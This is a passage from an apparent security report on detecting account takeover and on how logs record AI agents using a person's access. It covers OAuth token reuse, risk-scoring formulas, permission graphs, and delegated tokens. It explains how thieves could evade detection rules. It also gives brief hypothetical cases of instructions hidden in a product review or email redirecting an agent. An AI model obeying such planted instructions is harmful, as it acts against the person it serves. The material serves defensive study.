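Of the three groups, the organisational one is the least likely to come from security tools. An account's closest equivalent to an aircraft's recorded clearance is the description of its owner's role, but this covers only what the owner is permitted to do in general. A sales manager may be entitled to export the customer list on any night, and the role description can't show whether the manager wanted to export it tonight. Staff reports can fill some of this gap, since an employee who notices an export they didn't make can report it. Pöhn and Lüken call this using people as security sensors.

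### The signs of eight attacks

Pöhn and Lüken list the minimum data needed to recognise each of eight attacks, shown here with a short description of what the attacker does.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Minimum data |
|---|---|---|
| Password stuffing | Tries the same password on many accounts | Password in hashed form, IP addresses |
| Wordlist | Tries passwords from a prepared list | Usernames, failed attempts, IP addresses, perhaps known inputs |
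| Credential stuffing | Tries leaked pairs of usernames and passwords | Usernames, IP addresses |
| Brute force | Tries very large numbers of possible passwords | Usernames, failed attempts, IP addresses |
| Session hijacking | Takes over a session after the owner has logged in | A different IP address and device or browser fingerprint |
| Phishing | Tricks the owner into giving away the password | The email, and a login with a different IP address and fingerprint |
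| Human-in-the-middle | Intercepts traffic between the user and the service | A different IP address and reuse of session data |
| Malware | Runs malicious software on the user's device | Traffic to outside IP addresses, unusual behaviour |

A hashed password is a scrambled version that lets the system see that two attempts used the same password without storing the password itself.

The four guessing attacks are easier to recognise than the others because the attacker has no way in yet and has to keep trying. If one address tries five hundred usernames in ten minutes, an innocent explanation is very unlikely. A patient attacker can spread the guesses over many addresses and several weeks, which makes the pattern harder to detect but doesn't remove it.

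In the other four attacks, the attacker gets hold of a valid credential or the device itself. The evidence is then mostly a departure from the owner's habits, but owners depart from their habits too. Pöhn and Lüken mention somebody who has lost a smartphone and logs in from a new one. If that person is also staying at a hotel, both the address and the fingerprint will be different, as they would be in a hijacked session. A thief who controls the employee's own laptop through malware, however, has the usual address and fingerprint. The only sign left may be "unusual behaviour", which the paper doesn't define for an account.

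Detecting phishing can require records from more than one system. Suppose an employee receives an email at 10:02 with a link to a copy of the company's login page, and at 10:09 somebody logs in to the employee's account from a new address. Neither event is remarkable alone, but together they justify a phone call. The mail system records the email and the identity system records the login, so someone has to connect the two. If the thief instead phones the employee and pretends to be the bank, as in many of the cases the FBI describes, the mail system has no record of the contact.

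The table therefore gives the minimum data an analyst needs, which may not be enough to decide the case. Pöhn and Lüken would add more data where privacy allows. The eight attacks they cover don't include prompt injection or an agent's own misjudgement, which would fit, at best, under unusual behaviour.

### A token used twice

Pöhn and Lüken tried out the approach on a small OAuth installation with an authorisation server, a resource server acting as the photo site and a client acting as the printing service. It supported two kinds of grant. In the authorisation code grant, the client exchanges a short-lived code for an access token, as the printing service did. In the older implicit grant, the authorisation server sends the token straight to the user's browser, where it is easier to steal. The new version of OAuth drops the implicit grant because it is insecure.

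Each log entry contained the request's time, IP address and port, the line stating what the sender wanted, and the header, which contains the access token. Scripts simulated both the legitimate user and the attacker. In a normal run, the client obtains a token and uses it to fetch the user's name and email address. The client gets a new token each time it accesses protected data, so in this installation each token should appear in the log only once.

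A detection program repeatedly reads the log and raises an alarm when it finds a token that has already appeared. The attack script presents a stolen token, such as one a thief might get by intercepting the client's traffic. The detection program then displays the request on a screen for security staff.

The program's second signal is the name of the sending software, which web requests normally include. It flags any request that gives this name as curl, a tool for sending requests by typing commands. Programmers often use curl, but an ordinary user of this application would have no reason to.

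Three invented log entries show how the signals work.

| Time | IP address | Software | Token | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:05 | 192.0.2.10 | The client | A | None |
| 14:03:20 | 192.0.2.10 | The client | B | None |
| 14:03:50 | 198.51.100.7 | curl | B | Token used before, unusual software |

In this example, the thief's request triggers the alarm. If the thief had used token B at 14:03:10, before the client did, and had disguised the use of curl, the thief's request would have passed as normal and the client's would have triggered the alarm. The rule detects that a token has been used twice, which suggests that two parties hold it, but doesn't identify which one is the thief. Cancelling the token is sensible in either case, but it won't recover the data, because the program receives information about a request only after the server has received the request.

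A thief can avoid the rule in several ways. If the client never uses a stolen token, the thief can use it once without creating a duplicate. A thief with a stolen refresh token can get a new access token for every request, so each appears in the log only once. A thief who has phished the password can log in and receive new tokens, as the owner would. The curl signal is even easier to defeat, because the sender chooses the name that goes in the request and curl has an option for changing it.

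False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice. OAuth generally allows a client to use the same access token until it expires, and the example token in the bearer token standard lasts an hour. A printing service that fetched one photo every ten seconds during that hour would present its token 360 times, and the rule would flag every request after the first. Even a client that meant to use each token once might resend a request after a dropped connection. The curl signal would go off whenever a programmer tested the service or an administrator ran a routine script.

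Pöhn and Lüken's table suggests a better rule. For a human-in-the-middle attack, it lists reuse of session data together with a different IP address, whereas the test they describe flags reuse alone. Requiring both would avoid flagging the printing service if it sent all its requests from one address. But large services often use many addresses, and a phone gets a new one when it switches from a home network to a mobile one, so the rule could still flag legitimate use. It would also miss a thief working from the owner's computer.

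The original rule is much better suited to credentials that should work only once, such as authorisation codes. The 2012 OAuth standard requires the authorisation server to refuse a code that has already been used, and recommends revoking the tokens issued for it. Because reuse breaks the protocol, the server can act on it without assessing anyone's usual behaviour.

Logging the header stores a working token each time, and anyone who can read the log could use those tokens until they expire. Storing a hash of each token instead would avoid this and work just as well for spotting duplicates.

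### What the test left unmeasured

Pöhn and Lüken acknowledge that their test can show little. They were not allowed to use real identity logs, even with the names replaced, because the logs contain personal data. They had only the traffic from their scripts, and they did not evaluate how effective the approach was, so they report no detection rate or false alarm rate. They chose the two grants to compare a less secure one with a more secure one, but they report no comparison, and the malicious request they present used a token from the authorisation code grant.

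The scripts also made the task easy. The same researchers wrote the attack and the rule that caught it, and their legitimate client never reused a token. The test therefore shows only that a program can find a repeated token in a log and display it. The researchers used fixed rules because they had so little data. For real organisations, they suggest statistical methods such as the isolation forest, which looks for records that are easy to separate from the rest. They also plan to add outside sources and test the approach on real data.

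They cover the two higher levels briefly. Comprehension gets the table of attacks and one paragraph, in which they acknowledge that a suspicious pattern may have an innocent cause but give no procedure for deciding whether it does. Projection gets four sentences, which recommend an overview of accounts and their permissions, a network plan and information about earlier incidents, perhaps on a dashboard. They say the overview and the plan are for identifying the extent of malicious actions. This is largely comprehension in Endsley's sense, since it concerns what an intruder has already done. A list of permissions does show which systems the intruder could enter next, but not which one the intruder is likely to choose.

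The test didn't measure anyone's awareness either. Pöhn and Lüken cite Gutzwiller and colleagues, who point out that research often leaves people out, and they include staff reports among their sources. But they don't report testing their approach with an analyst. Their suggestion that it may give security staff "further insights" is a reasonable hope of the kind that Tyworth and colleagues found throughout the field.

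An artificial installation would be a good place to test an analyst's situation awareness, because the researchers wrote the scripts and know who sent every request. They could freeze the exercise after an alarm, as in Endsley's SAGAT method, and ask the analyst whose account the token gives access to, whether the owner's client or someone else sent the flagged request, and what else the holder could reach before the token expires. An analyst could probably answer the first question by looking up the token. The alarm alone would not be enough to answer the second, because it flags whichever request came later, regardless of who sent it.

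## Judging whether an account has been taken over

Comprehension here means using facts about a login, such as a repeated token or an unfamiliar network address, to work out who is using the account. A large service handles too many logins for people to judge each one, so software makes the first judgement, and often no person reviews it.

### Scoring a login

The usual method is risk-based authentication. After the user enters the right password, the service compares details of the login, such as the network address and the browser, with the account's earlier logins. The service lets the user in if the details look familiar and otherwise asks for more proof, such as a code sent to the owner's phone.

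Companies seldom publish how they decide what is strange. Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, carried out the first public evaluation of such a system, using data from the professional network LinkedIn. Their score compares how likely a login would be if it were an attack with how likely it would be if it were legitimate. For a login with two features, it is

score = [p(A|x₁) × p(x₁) / p(x₁|u,L)] × [p(A|x₂) × p(x₂) / p(x₂|u,L)] × p(u|A) / p(u|L)

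Each further feature adds another bracket.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| u | The account |
| x₁, x₂ | The login's features, such as its network address and browser |
| A, L | Attack, legitimate login |
| p(A\|x₁) | How likely a login with this feature is to be an attack (the feature's reputation) |
| p(x₁) | How common the feature is among all logins to the service |
| p(x₁\|u,L) | How common it is among this user's own legitimate logins |
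| p(u\|A) | This user's share of all attacks |
| p(u\|L) | This user's share of all legitimate logins |

The score includes the overall frequency p(x₁) because the attacker's habits are unknown. Freeman and colleagues assume that attackers choose a network and a browser without regard to whose account they are entering. Apart from reputation, an attack then looks like a login drawn at random from the whole service. The score rises when a login comes from a browser that is common across the service but new for this user. It falls sharply when the browser is one that this user always uses and hardly anyone else does, because an attacker would be unlikely to choose it by chance.

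The formula also treats the features as independent. They aren't fully independent, because phone browsers tend to be used on phone networks, but in the LinkedIn data the browser and network features still added useful information to each other.

A feature the user has never had before would make the denominator zero. To avoid this, the service reserves some probability for features that haven't appeared yet. If the user has logged in nine times from nine different addresses and the service allows for three new ones, each of the twelve gets a probability of 1/12. In the full method, a new address from a familiar internet provider gets a higher probability than one from a new country.

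The service then sets two thresholds. It admits logins that score below the lower one, refuses those that score above the upper one, and asks for more proof when the score falls between them.

### Five logins to one account

Suppose a service asks for more proof when a login scores above 1 and refuses the login when it scores above 100. To simplify the arithmetic, this example leaves out the reputation terms and assumes the user's share of attacks equals their share of legitimate logins, so the last factor is 1.

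The user nearly always logs in from home on a laptop. The home internet provider accounts for 5% of all logins to the service and 80% of this user's, which gives 0.05 / 0.80 = 0.0625. The laptop's browser accounts for 20% of all logins and 90% of this user's, which gives about 0.22. The score is 0.0625 × 0.22, or about 0.014.

Now the user logs in from a hotel on a new phone. The hotel's internet provider also carries 5% of all logins, and the phone's browser accounts for 10%. The user has never used either before, so the service gives each a 1% probability for this user. The score is (0.05 / 0.01) × (0.10 / 0.01) = 50.

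| Login | Provider | Browser | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner at home on the laptop | 0.0625 | 0.22 | 0.014 | Admitted |
| Owner at home on the new phone | 0.0625 | 10 | 0.625 | Admitted |
| Owner at the hotel on the new phone | 5 | 10 | 50 | Asked for proof |
| Thief elsewhere with the same kind of phone | 5 | 10 | 50 | Asked for proof |
| Thief working through the owner's laptop | 0.0625 | 0.22 | 0.014 | Admitted |

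The owner at the hotel and the thief with the phone get the same score. Pöhn and Lüken noted this ambiguity in a change of device. The reputation terms can separate the two scores. If logins from the thief's network are ten times as likely to be attacks as logins from the hotel's, the thief's score is ten times the owner's. The formula does not help detect the thief who works through the laptop.

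### Results at LinkedIn and Telenor

Freeman and colleagues built their model from six months of LinkedIn logins and tested it on the next six months, using only the IP address and the browser. They fitted the weight of each part of the formula to known takeovers. At a threshold that flagged 10% of legitimate logins, the model caught 95% of an attack by a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and 77% of the other accounts that LinkedIn knew had been taken over.

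A much simpler rule, flagging any login from a country new to the account, would have caught 99% of the botnet attack but only about 7% of those other accounts. The comparison somewhat understates how well the simple rule works, because LinkedIn already used country checks and the thieves who took those accounts had got past them. Still, it suggests that the thieves who get past a simple check are those who resemble the owner.

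Freeman and colleagues also simulated a thief who had copied the victim's browser details and used an IP address in the victim's country. The model caught 74% of these logins, but only 19% without the reputation terms. Knowing which networks attackers use therefore gave much more protection against this kind of thief than knowing the owner's habits.

In a later, larger test, Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022, *Pump Up Password Security!*) collected 31.3 million login attempts by 3.3 million customers of Telenor, a Norwegian telecommunications company, over a year. They used Freeman's formula without the reputation terms and replayed the legitimate logins in order to see how often the system would have bothered customers. They also simulated three kinds of attacker who already had the password, and represented a fourth by replaying 87 logins that Telenor's security team had identified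 as real takeovers.

The table gives the results for customers with twelve earlier logins.

| Attacker | Attacks caught | A typical customer has to give more proof |
|---|---|---|
| Uses addresses from anywhere in the world | 99% | Every 6th login |
| Uses an address in the victim's country and a popular browser | 99% | Every 4th login |
| Also imitates the victim's likely location, device and browser | 99% | Every 4th login |
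| The 87 real takeovers | 78% | Every 6th login |

The last row matters most because it covers real takeovers. The system caught 68 of the 87. To catch 72, it would have had to question a typical customer at more than half of their logins, and to catch 78, at every login. The 87 also include only the takeovers that somebody noticed, and the others may well have looked even more like the owner's activity.

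Most Telenor customers had far fewer than twelve logins, and the average was 3.8. The system works less well with so little history. When Wiefling and colleagues set it to stop 99% of attackers in the victim's country, people who logged in once a week or less had to give more proof almost every time.

It is hard to know how closely other companies' systems match these results. In *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited*, Makowski and Pöhn (2023) tested Google, Amazon and Facebook from the outside by logging in under varied conditions. Several of their test cases rarely triggered an extra check.

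### One hundred takeovers in a million logins

The percentages so far describe what happens to attacks and to legitimate logins separately. But an analyst who receives an alert needs to know how likely it is to be a real takeover. That depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all logins that are takeovers.

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 logins a day, and 100 of them are takeovers. A detector catches 95% of the takeovers and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate logins. It therefore raises 95 true alerts and 9,999 false ones (1% of 999,900), so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real.

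In general, if b is the base rate, d the share of takeovers the detector catches and f the share of legitimate logins it flags, then

share of alerts that are real = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

| False alarm rate (f) | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 48.7% |

Catching more takeovers barely changes the share of alerts that are false. If a detector caught all 100 takeovers but had a 1% false alarm rate, about 99 in 100 of its alerts would still be false. Almost all the improvement has to come from reducing false alarms, and even at a false alarm rate of one in ten thousand, about half the alerts would be false.

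The example's rate of 100 takeovers per million logins is also high compared with Telenor's data, which had 87 known takeovers in 12.5 million successful logins, or about seven per million. At Telenor's rate, only about 6% of alerts would be actual takeovers, even with a false alarm rate of 0.01%.

If an analyst needs ten minutes per alert, reviewing the alerts in the first row of the table would take about 1,680 hours a day, or 210 people on eight-hour shifts. The effect on comprehension may be a bigger problem than the staffing. An analyst who has found the last hundred alerts harmless will expect the next one to be harmless too, and may misread the evidence.

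### Asking the owner

Risk-based authentication is workable despite many false alarms because a suspicious login usually triggers an automatic question rather than a review by an analyst. Answering takes the owner half a minute, so a service can reasonably question thousands of people who have done nothing wrong.

Filtering the alerts by these answers also leaves a much higher share of real takeovers. Suppose the service sends a code to the owner's phone for each of the 10,094 flagged logins, and 98% of owners and 20% of thieves enter it correctly. About 200 owners and 76 thieves then fail. The analyst has about 276 cases to review, more than a quarter of them real, but the other 19 thieves have got in.

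The second check helps because it draws on different evidence. The network and browser show where a login came from, and the code shows who has the phone. If the same theft lets the thief pass both checks, the second adds very little. In the bank frauds the FBI describes, the owner reads the one-time code to the thief. Freeman and colleagues point out that a puzzle for telling people from bots is useless against a human thief, so the service needs a check by phone or email instead.

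Some owners fail, too. Wiefling and colleagues warn that people who log in only every few months may be surprised by the question and unable to answer it, perhaps because they no longer have the phone number. A service that treated every failure as a theft would lock these people out of their own accounts.

An analyst can also learn more by asking the account owner a question, such as "Did you export the customer list at 2 a.m.?", than by sending a code. The answer is evidence of what the owner intended, which neither the browser nor the phone can show. But the owner may have forgotten, and an employee who was stealing the list might falsely claim it was for a report.

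### Judging what happens after the login

A login check does not protect against session theft that happens afterwards. *Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense* (2026) focuses on intruders who already have a valid session. The evidence for detecting them has to come from what the person does with the account.

Palma, Kim and colleagues at Meta studied this problem in businesses' advertising accounts in *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026). A thief who takes over such an account can run fraudulent advertisements under an established business's good name. The researchers distinguish this from abuse, in which the rightful owner runs the fraudulent advertisements. The advertisements can look identical, but Meta should return a stolen account to its owner and penalise an owner who commits abuse.

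Researchers built an AI agent that works through an expert's checklist. For example, it checks whether the website in the advertisement is newly registered and whether the advertisement fits what its creator has made before. They then compared three ways of deciding 397 hard cases: the agent's own verdict, a set of learned rules applied to the evidence the agent had gathered, and trained human reviewers. Specialists had already judged each case and found 50 takeovers.

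| Who or what decided | Takeovers caught, of 50 | False alarms, of 347 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 46 | 138 |
| Learned rules using the agent's evidence | 33 | 41 |
| Human reviewers | 26 | 25 |

The people missed nearly half of the takeovers, and about half of the accounts they called stolen had not been stolen. The rules did about as well overall, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The agent caught almost all of the takeovers, but three out of four of its theft reports were wrong. These were hard cases, so none of the three would do this badly on ordinary ones.

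Harmless changes caused most of the agent's false alarms. In 109 of 138 cases, the business had changed the content or language of its advertisements or the countries it targeted, as businesses do when they expand. The rules removed about two thirds of these errors, but such changes still accounted for 32 of the rules' 41 false alarms.

One case shows how people can perceive the same facts and comprehend them differently. An account began advertising in a new language and to new countries, and sent people to a website that was 416 days old but new to this business. The human reviewer cleared the account, reassured by the website's age and by the established company paying for the advertisements. The rules classed it as a takeover, giving more weight to the account's lack of earlier advertisements and to the language and countries changing together. The specialist agreed that it was a takeover.

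About one in eight accounts in this sample had been stolen, because earlier checks had already removed the easy cases. This filtering makes human review practical. The reviewers wrongly flagged about 7% of the legitimate accounts, and at that rate, reviewing a million logins a day would produce about 70,000 false alarms daily.

Microsoft's results fit the same pattern. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports on a system that investigates security incidents at Microsoft's customers and raises further alerts. Customers graded 1,088 of these alerts and judged 80.1% of them correct. The figure was 81.0% for activity after a break-in but 72.9% for alerts about an intruder first getting in, because there is little evidence at that stage and an odd login is often harmless. Customers choose which alerts to grade, and the figures don't show how many intrusions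 the system missed. Still, it makes sense that comprehension gets easier as evidence accumulates, though that evidence consists of things the intruder has already done.

### Tracing where an intruder can go next

Projection here means predicting what an intruder will do next. An analyst can start with what the intruder is able to do. This includes more than the account's current permissions allow, because some permissions can be used to get others.

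Suppose a thief has taken over the account of the employee with the customer list. The company's permissions include these links.

| From | Link | To |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's account | may read | Customer list |
| Employee's account | may edit | Nightly report script |
| Nightly report script | runs with the permissions of | Reporting service |
| Reporting service | may read | Payroll records |
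| Reporting service | may reset the password of | Archive account |
| Archive account | may delete | Backups |

This is a permission graph, a map of accounts and resources with the links between them. To trace the thief's reach, the analyst starts with the employee's account, adds everything its permissions give access to, and repeats the step from each addition until nothing new turns up. The thief can read the customer list and edit the script. By adding a command to the script, the thief can act as the reporting service, which has access to the payroll records and can change the archive account's password. After changing that password, the thief can use the archive account to delete the backups. A list of the employee's own permissions would not include access to payroll or backups.

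Something similar happened at the bank Capital One in 2019, when an attacker obtained the records of over 100 million customers. The attacker controlled a cloud server that was allowed to take on a second role with permission to read the stored files.

Hu, Khurshid and colleagues (2023, revised 2026) automate this tracing for Amazon's cloud service in *TAC*. They went through more than 14,000 of the service's operations and identified 219 kinds of link along which permissions can pass. Their program repeats the steps above until it finds nothing new.

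The program was tested on settings from 500 invented companies, 31 small public examples and two real companies, all of which contained at least one path to a permission the intruder shouldn't have. It found a path every time. Three older tools missed 12%, 20% and 26% of the paths in the invented settings, and all three missed both of the real ones, which took five or more steps. The program raises no false alarms in the sense that every path it reports exists, since it lists a permitted operation for each step.

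These results are very good, but the tests included only two real companies, and a language model wrote the invented settings using known kinds of attack. The program also needs access to all of a company's settings. When Hu, Khurshid and colleagues hid some of them and allowed another version of the program up to 100 questions, that version missed 27% of the paths in the invented settings.

The error rates are also narrower in scope than Endsley's projection, because they cover only what the thief could do, not what the thief will choose to do. An air traffic controller can predict where an aircraft will be in two minutes because it can't turn round on the spot, but a thief with three paths open can take any of them or stop at the customer list.

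A company can still forecast an attacker's next move and act on it. In 2025 Microsoft announced a feature called predictive shielding, which uses Microsoft's data on exposed systems to pick out likely next targets during an attack and protect them before the attacker arrives. Microsoft said the feature often narrows tens of thousands of possible attack paths to the few most likely ones. This account comes from Microsoft itself, and such forecasts are hard to score because once a path is blocked, nobody finds out whether the attacker would have taken it.

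A thief is easier to recognise once they have started moving between machines. *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) describes a program of the same name that followed logins from one machine to another inside the company Dropbox. Suppose a thief on Alice's laptop logs in to a shared server as Alice, steals Bob's password there and logs in to a third machine as Bob. On its own, the second login looks like Bob's. The program links the two logins and looks for a path that switches to somebody else's credentials and ends at a machine the first person hasn't used.

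This combination is much rarer than a merely unusual login. At Dropbox, flagging every new link between machines would have produced more than 1,600 alerts a month. Hopper produced about nine false alerts a day, or 0.12% of the logins it examined, and caught 309 of 327 attacks. One of those attacks was an exercise by Dropbox's own security testers, and the rest were simulated. Real attacks are so rare that nearly every alert would still be false, but a small team can read nine alerts a day.

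### What takeover detection rests on

All these methods need an account with one owner whose habits are fairly stable. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) notes that systems that monitor behaviour throughout a session can become less accurate when a user is injured, stressed or changes habits. *On fair and realistic performance evaluations for graph-based lateral movement detectors* (2026) attributes many false alarms inside company networks to rare but legitimate behaviour. An account that several people use has no single set of habits. Meta's agent mistook ten advertising agencies for thieves, and Dropbox's employees used shared service accounts for ordinary work so often that Ho and colleagues had to exclude about 42,000 such logins.

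Detection also depends on the impostor differing from the owner in some way that the system records. Half of the attacks that Hopper missed involved simulated thieves who moved between machines only through links that legitimate users had used on at least three earlier days. Hopper missed the other half because of mistakes in the company's records about its machines.

When the owner's usual habits don't settle whether an account has been taken over, somebody has to be able to ask the owner and trust the answer. A service account has nobody to ask, an owner who is behind the fraud has reason to lie, and an honest owner may be asleep. If an employee's account starts exporting the customer list at 2 a.m. and the employee doesn't answer the phone until seven, the company has to decide before then whether to block an export that the employee may well have wanted.

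## What the logs show when an AI agent uses a person's access

Takeover detectors compare a login with the owner's habits and treat a large difference as a sign of theft. An AI agent with the owner's access is neither the owner nor a thief, and it has its own patterns of activity. The overseer therefore has to perceive whether a person or a program made the request, which the designers of older logs had little reason to record.

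### Five signals in three settings

An analyst looking for a takeover can check the network address, the device, the timing, the user's typing and mouse movements, and the client program (the software that sends the request). How much these signals reveal about an agent depends on where it runs.

| Signal | Agent on the employee's own machine | Agent in a provider's cloud | Agent in the employee's logged-in browser |
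|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | The employee's | The provider's, shared with other customers | The employee's |
| Device | The employee's | A rented machine like many others | The employee's |
| Timing | Any hour, often very fast | Any hour, often very fast | Any hour, at the speed of clicks |
| Typing and mouse | None if it sends requests directly | None if it sends requests directly | Present, but unlike a person's |
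| Client program | Often a script or command-line tool | Often the provider's software | The employee's usual browser |

The network address helps only with the cloud agent, and it helps less as time passes. Suppose the agent's cloud provider carries 2% of all logins to a service and the employee has never logged in through that provider. In Freeman and colleagues' formula, with the same 1% allowance for new providers as in the earlier example, the address multiplies the login's score by 0.02 / 0.01 = 2. A few months later, the agent makes half of the employee's logins, and the factor has dropped to 0.02 / 0.50 = 0.04. A thief who rents a server from the same provider now gets the same low factor.

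Device details have a similar weakness. A cloud agent's details identify the product at best, because the provider runs thousands of near-identical machines.

When an agent uses a person's access, the time of a request loses most of its value as a sign of account takeover. Activity at 2 a.m. is odd for an employee who sleeps at night, but normal once the employee has an agent that works overnight. Speed is more informative. South gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it will get the most clicks, which could set off hundreds of requests in seconds. A person can't work that fast but a thief's script can, so speed helps distinguish software from people, but not a legitimate agent from a thief's script.

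Typing and mouse movements are the best signal for detecting an agent in a browser. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website that recorded visitors' behavior, and had seven browsing agents and a group of people use it to book flights, shop and visit a forum. Browser details were little help when several agents shared them, but typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from the people and from each other. A classifier trained on these features detected all seven agents, while bot detection from the internet security company Cloudflare detected one.

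The website has to record every movement to do this, and an ordinary access log records none. Agent makers could also add human-looking pauses and wobbles if websites began to block agents without them.

The client program's name is the weakest of the five signals because the sender chooses it. When an agent works in the employee's browser, the log correctly records that browser's name, even though the agent made the request.

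### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

A company that wants to keep AI agents out of its customers' accounts first has to recognise them. Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has a built-in agent that can shop on Amazon while the customer is logged in. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes a court's description of the agent taking screenshots of the page and sending them to Perplexity's servers, which send back navigation instructions. The clicks happen in the customer's browser, so Amazon receives the customer's usual IP address, device and session.

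Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 and accused it of passing the agent off as a person using an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026), that the agent does nothing different from an individual who visits the same site with a web browser. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that an agent's mouse movements differ slightly from a person's, but what an ordinary log records is nearly the same for both.

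In March 2026 a federal judge barred the agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon's store. The Ninth Circuit overturned that order on 4 August. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that when a customer gives the agent a task, the customer is the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under the federal anti-hacking law or its Californian counterpart. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left this ruling in place on 10 September.

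The case is now back before the lower court. Constantin (2026) reported on 21 September, in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, that Amazon had filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also blocked Meta's Muse from its store.

The August ruling settles, for now, whom the law treats as having accessed the account, but an overseer needs to know whether the agent did what the customer wanted. If instructions hidden in a product review led a customer's agent to buy the wrong television, the ruling's logic would still make the customer the one who accessed the store.

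### Impersonation and delegation

Amazon has this difficulty because the agent uses the customer's own session. This is impersonation, in which the agent presents the person's password, session or token, so the service can log only the person's name. In delegation, the agent presents a token that names both the person and the agent.

In an October 2025 paper for the OpenID Foundation, South calls for delegation to replace impersonation, because services often log an agent's requests exactly as if the user had made them. Oswal and Cadeddu, who work for a company that builds controls for agents, go further in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026). They claim that when an agent uses a person's credential, every downstream log is the same as if the person had acted. This is slightly too strong, since a cloud agent's network address can reveal that an agent acted,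 but the field that records the account is the same in both cases.

The standard method for delegation, RFC 8693, is a 2020 extension of OAuth that predates today's agents. It describes how a program can exchange tokens it already has for a new one. For an agent, the exchange works as follows.

1. The employee logs in, and the agent receives a token that stands for the employee (the subject token).
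2. The agent proves its own identity and receives a token that stands for itself (the actor token).
3. The agent sends both tokens to the authorisation server and asks for access to the customer database.
4. The server checks that this agent may act for this employee, and issues a new token with both names in it.
5. The agent presents the new token to the customer database, which can record both names.

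The body of the new token might look like this, with invented names.

```
{
  "iss":   "company-login-server",
  "aud":   "customer-database",
  "exp":   1796177100,
  "scope": "customers.export",
  "sub":   "employee-204",
  "act":   { "sub": "sales-agent-17" }
}
```

The first two fields name the server that issued the token and the service that should accept it. The third is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 2:05 a.m. on 2 December 2026. The "sub" field holds the subject, the person whose rights the agent is using, and "act" holds the actor, the party making the request. If the sales agent passed the job to a second agent, the second agent would become the actor and the sales agent's name would be nested inside the same field. An investigator could then follow the chain back to the employee.

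RFC 8693 also allows an exchange that returns a token without an actor, which amounts to impersonation, so using the standard doesn't guarantee that the log will name both the person and the agent. A third arrangement gives the agent its own service account. The 2 a.m. export would produce a different log entry under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Time | Account | Actor | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
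| Agent uses the employee's token | 02:00:14 | employee-204 | (blank) | Export customer list | Success |
| Agent has its own account | 02:00:14 | sales-agent-17 | (blank) | Export customer list | Success |
| Agent has a delegated token | 02:00:14 | employee-204 | sales-agent-17 | Export customer list | Success |

The second line shows that an agent made the export but not for whom, which matters if thirty salespeople share the agent. Only the third line shows both that an agent made the export and which person it was acting for.

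The service must also copy the actor's name from the token into its log, but older services have no field for it. South suggests putting a gateway in front of them that reads the new kind of token and swaps it for the simple key the old service expects. This keeps the old service running, but an analyst will find both names only in the gateway's log, not in the service's own.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

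A token that names an agent shows which agent received it, but not whether that agent is the one using it now. In August 2025, thieves exploited this by using tokens that belonged to Drift, a chat agent that Salesloft sold to businesses for their websites. Many of these businesses had used OAuth to connect Drift to their customer records at Salesforce.

The thieves took the tokens from Drift's cloud systems. Between about 8 and 18 August, they used the tokens to access Salesforce, exported records from hundreds of companies and searched the records for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

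Google's security researchers described the campaign that month and published the addresses and client names the thieves had used. Many of the addresses belonged to Tor, a network that hides where its users are, and some of the client names were those of general-purpose Python tools. The old takeover signals worked better here than they often do for people, because Drift ran on its own company's servers and had no reason to connect through Tor. Unlike a person, a chat agent doesn't travel or switch phones, so an unfamiliar address is strong evidence of theft if the agent always runs on the same servers. Someone still had to check the logs for these signals, and the exports went on for ten days.

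The OAuth 2.1 draft recommends a second secret, a key, for each token. This might not have stopped the thieves, because they had been inside the systems that stored the tokens and could have taken any keys kept there. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes keeping such keys in secure hardware that never releases them.

### Proposals for giving agents an identity

In Ganesan's design, a separate program called the authenticator holds the keys and signs requests on the agent's behalf, so the agent never holds a key. The employee first signs a mandate with a passkey, a login key that stays on a phone or computer. The mandate lists the services and actions the agent may use, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. When the agent requests an action, the authenticator signs the request if the mandate allows it. The software that runs the agent, not the language model,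 supplies the service's address, so a planted instruction can't trick the agent into logging in to an impostor's site with a real key.

The authenticator also records every request it signs or refuses, including the agent, the person who signed the mandate, the action, the target and the outcome. Each record contains a hash of the one before, so altering an old record would break the chain. These records would be a far better source for an overseer than today's logs. Ganesan acknowledges that nobody has built a full implementation yet, and that an attacker who plants instructions can still misuse any service the mandate permits. If the employee's mandate covers exporting the customer list, the authenticator will sign an export even when the instruction came from a stranger's email. The company could require fresh approval for every export, but any export requested while the employee was asleep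 would then have to wait.

Web Bot Auth is a separate proposal for websites, which South describes as a passport for agents. The agent's provider adds a cryptographic signature to each request, and the website can check it regardless of the address the request came from. Cloudflare and several other companies support the proposal. The signature identifies the provider but not the customer or the purpose. It also depends on providers being willing to identify their agents, and Amazon's treatment of Comet and Muse gives them a reason not to.

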